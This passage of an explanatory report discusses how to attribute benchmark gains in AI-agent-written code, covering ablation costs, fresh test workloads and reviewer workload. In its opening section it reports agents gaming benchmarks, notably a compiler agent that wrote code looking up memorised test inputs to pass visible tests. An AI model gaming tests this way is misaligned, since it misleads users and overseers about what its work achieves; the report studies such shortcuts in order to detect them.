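Testing on new data of exactly the same form may not reveal a shortcut. For instance, the GPU program without boundary checks passed on one grid size and crashed on a larger one. New workloads should cover the sizes and uses expected in practice.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used combinations of features to detect benchmark shortcuts. It gave agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The visible tests checked each feature separately, while the hidden tests combined the same features in realistic ways. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but with Claude Code the pass rate on the hidden tests was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on the search method. In one extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that looked up memorised test inputs.

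Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two pass rates reward hacking, which is too broad because features can also fail to work together through ordinary mistakes. The distinction matters less to a reviewer dividing up a gain, because a part that raises only the visible score shouldn't be credited with improving the program, whether or not the agent was trying to cheat. Longer searches didn't reliably reduce the difference in pass rates, so a reviewer can't assume that an agent will correct it with more time.

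Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar problem on their contest tasks. They used the contest's private tests to rescore 30 combinations of an evolutionary system and a problem. Performance on these tests improved in nine cases, stayed the same in 12, and got worse in nine despite a better public score. On one problem, one system's programs gained 1,606 rating points and another's lost 1,610, although both had improved on the public tests.

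If the new test differs too much from the old one, a real improvement can look like a shortcut. He et al. report that after 300 rounds of autoresearch, the average gain on the score the agent optimised was 2.0 to 2.6 times the gain on held-out tests. But their held-out tests were related tasks instead of equivalent ones. For example, when an agent improved training for school-level maths problems, they also tested the model on science questions and harder maths. A model that had truly become better at school maths could show little improvement on those. The factor of 2.0 to 2.6 therefore includes some useful specialisation as well as overfitting.

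Their way of separating the scores is still worth copying. The agent optimises one score. Every ten rounds, the system checks a second score and may undo recent edits if the two diverge. The researchers calculate a third score once, at the end, and nothing in the system uses it. Likewise, a reviewer who uses fresh questions to decide which parts to drop needs another unused set to measure the final program.

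### When the user wants tuning, more calls or specialisation

A gain can still be useful when its explanation is unimpressive. Finding that it came from tuning undermines only the claim that the agent discovered a better method. If better constants make a program faster, its users benefit as much as they would from a new algorithm, and the old code stays easy to maintain. In mathematics, a better arrangement of circles is a valid result even if the program found it through tuning alone.

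Extra calls can also be worth paying for. In the constructed example, B adds 8 points to the baseline with four additional calls per question. A company that answers a few valuable questions a day may find that worth the money, while a free service with millions of users may not. The reviewer should report that B improves accuracy by using extra calls, and state what those calls cost.

Specialisation is harder to judge because fitting a program to one fixed workload can be good engineering, as Cui and colleagues point out. Programmers often measure how people use a program and optimise it for the most common cases. Saving the result of a calculation is sensible if a company runs it on the same data every night, but it is a shortcut if the benchmark repeats the calculation only to time it more accurately.

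What counts as an equivalent workload therefore depends on what the program is for. The reviewer should agree on this with the user before choosing fresh data, since almost any specialised part will fail on a workload that is different enough. Cui and colleagues recommend stating in the task description how far an improvement has to generalise, which also gives the agent a fair chance to meet the requirement.

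### The order of the controls

The check for shortcuts should come first, because tuning the old program on a faulty benchmark could just teach it the same shortcut. The computing budget should come before tuning, since a tuner that is free to raise the number of iterations can buy a better score with computation. A reviewer can work through the controls in this order:

1. Rescore the baseline, the full change and the full change without each part on fresh, equivalent workloads. Remove any part that helps only on the old ones, and use fresh workloads for the remaining steps.
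2. Record the calls, tokens and running time of both programs. Choose the resource that matters to the user and compare the programs at the same level of it.
3. Tune the constants of both programs within that budget, with the same number of trials for each. Tune on one set of workloads and measure the result on another.
4. Examine the new structure behind whatever gain remains. Replacing it with a simple substitute shows whether its design matters, and a literature search shows whether anyone has used it before.

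Suppose the scores in the constructed example are the same on fresh questions. The full change gains 12 points, of which 6 remain at one call per question. If C's longer output limit is the best setting that tuning finds for the old program, that program reaches 61, and the remaining gain of 5 points comes from the new algorithm. For a user willing to run five calls per question, the comparison is 72 with the algorithm against 69 without it, so the algorithm adds 3 points.

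## What attribution costs at scale

Checking for shortcuts, matching computation and tuning the old program all add measurements to an experiment that may already need many. The price of an attribution is

cost = versions tested × runs per version × price per run.

Suppose a change has 12 parts, one benchmark run costs $50, and each version gets seven runs. Seven runs are enough to detect A's 3-point effect in the constructed example when scores have a standard deviation of 2 points.

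| Method | Versions | Runs | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full change against baseline | 2 | 14 | $700 |
| Leave-one-out | 13 | 91 | $4,550 |
| ddmin, worst case | 180 | 1,260 | $63,000 |
| Shapley values from 20 sampled orders | at most 240 | 1,680 | $84,000 |
| Every subset | 4,096 | 28,672 | $1,433,600 |

Leave-one-out costs less than a tenth as much as any of the methods below it. Also measuring the baseline and each part alone would double its cost to $9,100. The ddmin figure assumes the maximum of p² + 3p tests, but the search needs far fewer if one part produced the gain.

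Exact Shapley values would require scoring every subset of the parts. A method that needs less computation estimates them by picking 20 random orders, adding the parts one at a time in each, and averaging what each part added. In the constructed example, A adds between 0 and 5 points depending on the order, so estimating its Shapley value of 1.83 from 20 random orders would give a standard error of about 0.44, even if every score were exact.

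Time can be a tighter limit than money. If a run takes 30 minutes on the only available machine, leave-one-out takes about two days, ddmin up to 26 days, and testing every subset about 20 months. More machines help leave-one-out most, because all 91 runs can happen at once. In ddmin, the versions tested in each round depend on the results of the previous round, so the rounds must run in sequence.

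### Prices of real runs

Some experiments cost about fifty dollars, and others cost far more. In *Code evolution for link prediction in complex networks*, Vlaskin and Altmann (2026) used an evolutionary coding agent to write programs that predict missing connections in a network. A search that produced about 1,000 valid programs cost $52.50 with Gemini models and $9.60 with Qwen models.

Their ablations removed parts of the search system, such as its preference for high-scoring programs, so testing each version meant repeating the whole search. They ran each version once because of the cost, and concluded that every part they removed was important. One run can't show whether a drop in score is larger than the normal variation between searches. Seven runs of the original system and its four altered versions would have cost about $1,840 at the Gemini price. Waiting may have been the bigger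 obstacle, since the system spent most of its time testing programs.

Attributing the gain of a finished program usually takes less compute than attributing the gain of the system that wrote it. Vlaskin and Altmann's best programs don't call a language model, and the search rejected any program that took more than 20 minutes to evaluate. A reviewer could remove a feature from one of these programs and measure it again without running another search.

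Programs that are themselves agents cost much more to test. Deng and colleagues' PerfAgent used an average of $2.88 per task on a benchmark of 102 tasks, or about $294 for one pass. At that price, leave-one-out on a 12-part change, with seven runs of each version, would cost about $26,700. Testing every subset the same way would cost more than $8 million.

### The cost in reviewers' time

Somebody also has to divide the change into parts, check that each version is a fair comparison, and read the results. Reviewers may have little time for this. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the mean number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month.

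The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The nature of the reviews changed too:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so reviewers had more code to divide up as well as more requests to read. The shares of reverted changes and follow-up fixes stayed flat. This is some evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but little evidence about unnecessary parts, which can stay in a program for years without causing a revert. The company gave developers unlimited access to AI tools, so its experience may be more extreme than most.

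Other evidence suggests that reviewing AI-written code takes extra effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. AI review may not help. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used it didn't report less difficulty keeping up. But overloaded teams may be more likely to adopt AI review, which could hide a benefit.

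Full attribution for every pull request is unrealistic. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, reached $856 per developer in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. Leave-one-out, at $4,550, would cost more than 200 times as much. Most pull requests add features or fix bugs and have no benchmark gain to attribute, so teams have to reserve the method for the few that have one.

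### Cheaper experiments and how they can fail

#### Removing parts in groups

A reviewer can first remove several parts together and test the individual parts only if the score falls. With 12 parts in four groups of three, the first stage needs five versions and costs $1,750. Each group that matters then adds three versions:

| Groups that matter | Versions | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $2,800 |
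| 2 | 11 | $3,850 |
| 3 | 14 | $4,900 |
| 4 | 17 | $5,950 |

Grouping therefore saves money only if the important parts are in one or two groups. If they are in three or four, ordinary leave-one-out is cheaper.

Groups can also hide effects. If one part adds three points and another part of the same group subtracts three, removing the group leaves the score unchanged, so the reviewer doesn't learn that dropping the harmful part would help. Two redundant parts each look useless when they are in different groups, but putting them in the same group reveals their joint effect because both are removed at once. Grouping parts by purpose makes redundant parts more likely to end up together.

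#### Screening first and confirming the survivors

The reviewer could instead run every version twice, keep the parts that seem to matter, and test those with more runs. If the standard deviation is 2 points per run, the measured effect of removing a part also has a standard deviation of 2 points. Suppose the reviewer keeps a part if removing it lowers the average score by at least one point. The reviewer would then drop a part worth 3 points 16% of the time and keep a useless part 31% of the time.

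If three of the 12 parts are worth 3 points each and the rest nothing, about five parts survive screening on average. Screening costs $1,300. Seven new runs of the full change, and seven of each version with one surviving part removed, cost about $2,200. The $3,500 total is only 23% less than leave-one-out costs, and the reviewer has a substantial chance of missing an important part. Reusing the screening runs in the final estimate would save a little more but also inflate the estimates, since some parts survived through luck.

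A language model can screen parts without running anything, as in the self-audit described earlier, where models justified each piece of their own patches. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) tested how well models can predict which of two proposed edits to a machine-learning program will work. The models saw each edit's description, a reason it might help, and the planned implementation. They judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict counted only if the two answers agreed.

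When one edit in a pair had improved the score and the other hadn't, the verdicts were right 79.5% of the time. But accuracy fell sharply as the program accumulated successful edits. On a larger set that included some pairs in which both edits had succeeded, accuracy was 82.8% early in a search and 56.9% after three or more successes, where guessing would give 50%. The models also gave verdicts more often later in the search, on 85% of pairs compared with 76% early on.

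Ji and Ding restored accuracy on late pairs to 83.5% by showing the models similar edits from the same search, each with a note of whether it had worked. When they showed the entire history instead, accuracy was 70.8%. The late pairs may have been harder for reasons other than the number of earlier edits, so that number may not explain the whole fall in accuracy.

The same kind of screening also improved whole searches. On nanochat, an agent that proposed and ran one idea at a time improved the score by an average of 7.1% in 100 experiments. Choosing the best of five proposals raised this to 8.4%, and adding the memory of similar attempts raised it to 10.7%. The comparison counts only training runs and leaves out the 20 model calls needed for each choice among five proposals. Ji and Ding didn't test predictions about the parts of a finished change. These parts depend on many other edits,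 as late proposals do, so a reviewer should measure at least a few of the parts that the model rejects.

#### Short proxy runs

A proxy run replaces the full measurement with a smaller one, such as shorter training or a sample of the data. If each proxy run costs $5 instead of $50, the cost of leave-one-out falls to $455. Confirming three important parts with seven full-scale runs each, plus seven of the complete change, adds $1,400.

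LinkedIn uses small runs to catch broken models early. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents write new training programs. Each program first runs on one graphics processor, for 30 training steps by default, before full training on many. This test checks that the loss falls and the numbers remain stable. In an ablation, a similar test could keep a broken version from using up seven expensive runs.

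Passing such a test is a poor predictor of the final score. At LinkedIn, 92 of 115 attempts completed full training, and 15 of those 92 missed the quality requirements. Ray and colleagues score converted models before full training, but they haven't checked how well those scores predict the results afterwards.

A proxy can even make the wrong part look responsible for the gain. In Ji and Ding's nanochat experiments, which gave each training run 30 minutes, the largest single improvement came from a smaller batch size. Smaller batches usually allow more updates in a fixed time, so the benefit might shrink or disappear in longer training. The route-planning modules in Yu and colleagues' experiment also switched ranks when the limit changed from rounds to seconds.

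A reviewer can test whether short runs are a good proxy for full runs by measuring the baseline, the full change and two or three of the reduced versions at both lengths. If the short runs rank them differently from the full runs, the short runs can't be used to divide the gain among the parts. Even if the rankings match, they may not match for the remaining versions, so the important parts still need full runs.

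#### One idea per submission

The agent could be told to submit one idea at a time, so that each idea is measured separately. Measuring the baseline and 12 successive versions costs $4,550, the same as leave-one-out, and there is no extra cost if the search already measures every edit properly. The reviewer learns how much each idea added when the agent submitted it, but not how much it contributes to the finished program.

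The rule can also block useful combinations, as when an agent in the constructed example submits A before C and discards it.

In *Personal AI, On Personal Devices*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2026) used a large model to improve a personal assistant that runs on a small one. The large model could propose edits to four kinds of component: the small model's weights, the software that runs it, the agent's instructions, and its tools and memory. The system accepted a proposal only if it fixed the type of failure it targeted and lowered performance on every other type by no more than 1%. On three benchmarks, allowing edits to all four kinds gave scores 5.5 to 16.5 points higher than allowing edits to only one.

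This shows that confining a search to one kind of component can worsen its results. It is weaker evidence against submitting one idea at a time, because a search that edited all four components in separate steps might do just as well. Saad-Falcon and colleagues argue that many failures need coordinated edits, but they didn't compare joint proposals with the same edits made in sequence.

One idea should therefore be able to include several edits if the agent explains why they depend on each other. Putting each idea in a separate commit of the same pull request also avoids sending twelve pull requests to reviewers who are already short of time.

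### Recording attribution during the search

A search measures hundreds of programs anyway, so it can save information about its edits without further test runs. Lin and colleagues' component-aware feedback does this by comparing the code of two programs directly, without asking a language model to summarise the edit. If p is the older program, p′ the newer one, p[n] the code of the component named n, and μ the list of all metrics, each record contains

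C = {n : p[n] ≠ p′[n]} and Δ = μ(p′) − μ(p).

C is the set of functions and constants that the edit added, removed or modified. Δ is the change in each metric. For the ranking programs in the experiment, the metrics included ranking quality, the share of relevant documents found, and the number of model calls and tokens.

The older program is either the immediate parent or the seed, the program the search started from. The model that writes the next edit normally receives the ten most recent comparisons with a parent. It receives comparisons with the seed only when progress stalls.

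Lin and colleagues added these records to an existing system, AdaEvolve, and ran each version three times on twelve datasets, with 100 rounds per run. The improvement reported earlier is an average, and results varied widely between datasets. The score was 33.5% higher than AdaEvolve's on one dataset of mathematical theorems and 26.4% lower on a set of competition maths problems. On ten of the twelve datasets, the system with the records reached AdaEvolve's final search score, typically after 31 rounds, which is a large saving if test runs make up most of the cost.

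The records also seemed to help the programs work on other datasets. Programs evolved on biology questions and then tested on four other datasets scored 90% as high as programs evolved on those datasets, compared with 79% for AdaEvolve.

#### Quality without a price

When the search rewarded only ranking quality, the final programs used an average of 71,800 tokens per query, compared with 53,700 for AdaEvolve's programs. The records listed token use, but the search did not reward programs for using fewer tokens. Once the objective included token use, the averages fell to 12,676 with the records and 14,243 without. Recording token use is therefore not enough to control it, and the score used to select programs has to include it.

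An ablation on three of the datasets tests how much of the improvement comes from the extra metrics and how much from linking them to the edited components. AdaEvolve alone averaged 0.358 on unseen queries. Adding the metrics raised the average to 0.382, and linking them raised it to 0.403. The gain from linking is less certain than these averages suggest, because on biology the score was higher without the link, at 0.635 against 0.613. With three runs per dataset and standard deviations of up to 0.06, noise could explain much of the difference.

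The method also helped little when the program had only one metric. On a circle-packing problem, it scored 2.617 and AdaEvolve scored 2.619. On a signal-processing problem with competing goals, it scored 0.698 against 0.651.

#### Joint credit

Each record links one score change to all the components that changed. Comparing many records may not separate the components' effects, because a function called `rerank` could have different code in each of ten records, and a single measurement also contains noise. The records are more useful for choosing which parts to ablate, starting with those that changed when the score rose most.

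Records are easier to compare when several edits start from the same program. In Ray and colleagues' system for improving existing models, agents typically test four candidates at once, all based on the current best version. Once all the trials in a round have finished, the system keeps the best candidate if it beats that version. It doesn't combine useful edits from different candidates. Keeping the losing candidates' results would show which other edits had also improved on the same starting point and were worth trying again.

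The records should also include the exact edit. In Ji and Ding's experiments, lowering a setting called weight decay from 0.2 to 0.15 didn't help, but raising it to 0.35 in three steps did. A record containing only "weight decay, no improvement" could have discouraged the agent from trying the increase. Of the edits their system kept, 87% belonged to families that had also produced failures.

### Smaller gains late in a search

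Attribution takes more computation as a search continues, because the gains get smaller. Ji and Ding analysed public logs of AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve the code behind published machine-learning papers. In the first two rounds, 70% of its edits improved the score, by an average of 3.6%. From the sixth round on, 43% of the edits helped, by an average of 0.3%. The final quarter of Lin and colleagues' searches improved the score by a median of less than 1%.

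An effect of 0.3% is a twelfth of 3.6%, so by the sample-size formula, detecting it takes 144 times as many runs if the noise stays the same. If seven runs of each version were enough for a typical early edit, a typical late edit would need about 1,000. At $50 a run, that is roughly $50,000 per version.

Some of the late successes may not be real. Useless edits often look better in a single noisy comparison, so a 43% success rate could include many edits that did nothing. However, some of AutoSOTA's metrics may have little noise, and its failures also include crashes.

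Testing all the late edits as one group usually makes more sense. Reverting the last 20 edits together requires one extra version and shows whether the group contributed anything. If it did, the reviewer can keep the edits or divide them into a few smaller groups. Discarding each edit because its own effect is too small to measure would be a mistake. Many small edits can add up, as they did in the DNA simulation that GEVO improved.

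### When attribution is worth its price

The total gain should be measured first, because many changes have no gain to attribute. Ray and colleagues ran their search on 100 production pipelines and compared each selected model with the original on data the search had never used. Only 28 improved. At the illustrative prices, running leave-one-out on all 100 would cost $455,000 if each change had 12 parts. Measuring the total gain for all 100, then removing parts only from the 28 that improved, would cost $187,600.

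After that, the right experiment depends on what the reviewer has to decide:

| Decision | Versions to measure | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the whole change | Baseline and full change | $700 |
| Drop one expensive part | Full change with and without it | $700 |
| Reuse one part in another program | That program with and without it | $700 |
| Choose which of 12 parts to drop | Full change, and full change without each part | $4,550 |
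| Find which pairs of parts interact | Baseline, each part alone and each pair | $27,650 |

Checking the total gain is enough when the change will stay in the program it was written for, takes little compute to run and little work to maintain, and can be reverted as a whole. The comparison still needs fresh test questions and a fair computing budget. If the gain is confirmed, knowing which of several edits produced it wouldn't change what the reviewer does.

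Attribution is worth paying for when the answer could change a decision and a wrong decision would cost more than the experiment. Suppose a program like the one in the constructed example answers a million questions a month, and each model call costs one cent. The majority vote B makes four extra calls per question, so it costs $40,000 a month. A $700 test of whether B still helps is worth paying for even if there is only a small chance that the company will drop B.

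Attribution is also worth the effort before a team builds an expensive training run around a new idea, or before anyone cites the result as evidence that an AI system can invent algorithms, because both depend on the idea having caused the gain. A reviewer should also isolate any part that removes a safety check or looks like a benchmark shortcut, even if it seems to contribute little.

In one of Ray and colleagues' examples, agents improved a system that recommends new connections by 9.3% after 49 trials, measured by how many relevant people appeared among its first 1,000 suggestions. The new version had a simpler but wider network, looked at more neighbouring members, averaged the results of four passes through the model, and used different training settings. The paper doesn't divide the gain among these changes. Averaging four passes probably adds the most computation to each recommendation,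 so the reviewer could start by testing that change alone, comparing the new version with one pass and with four.
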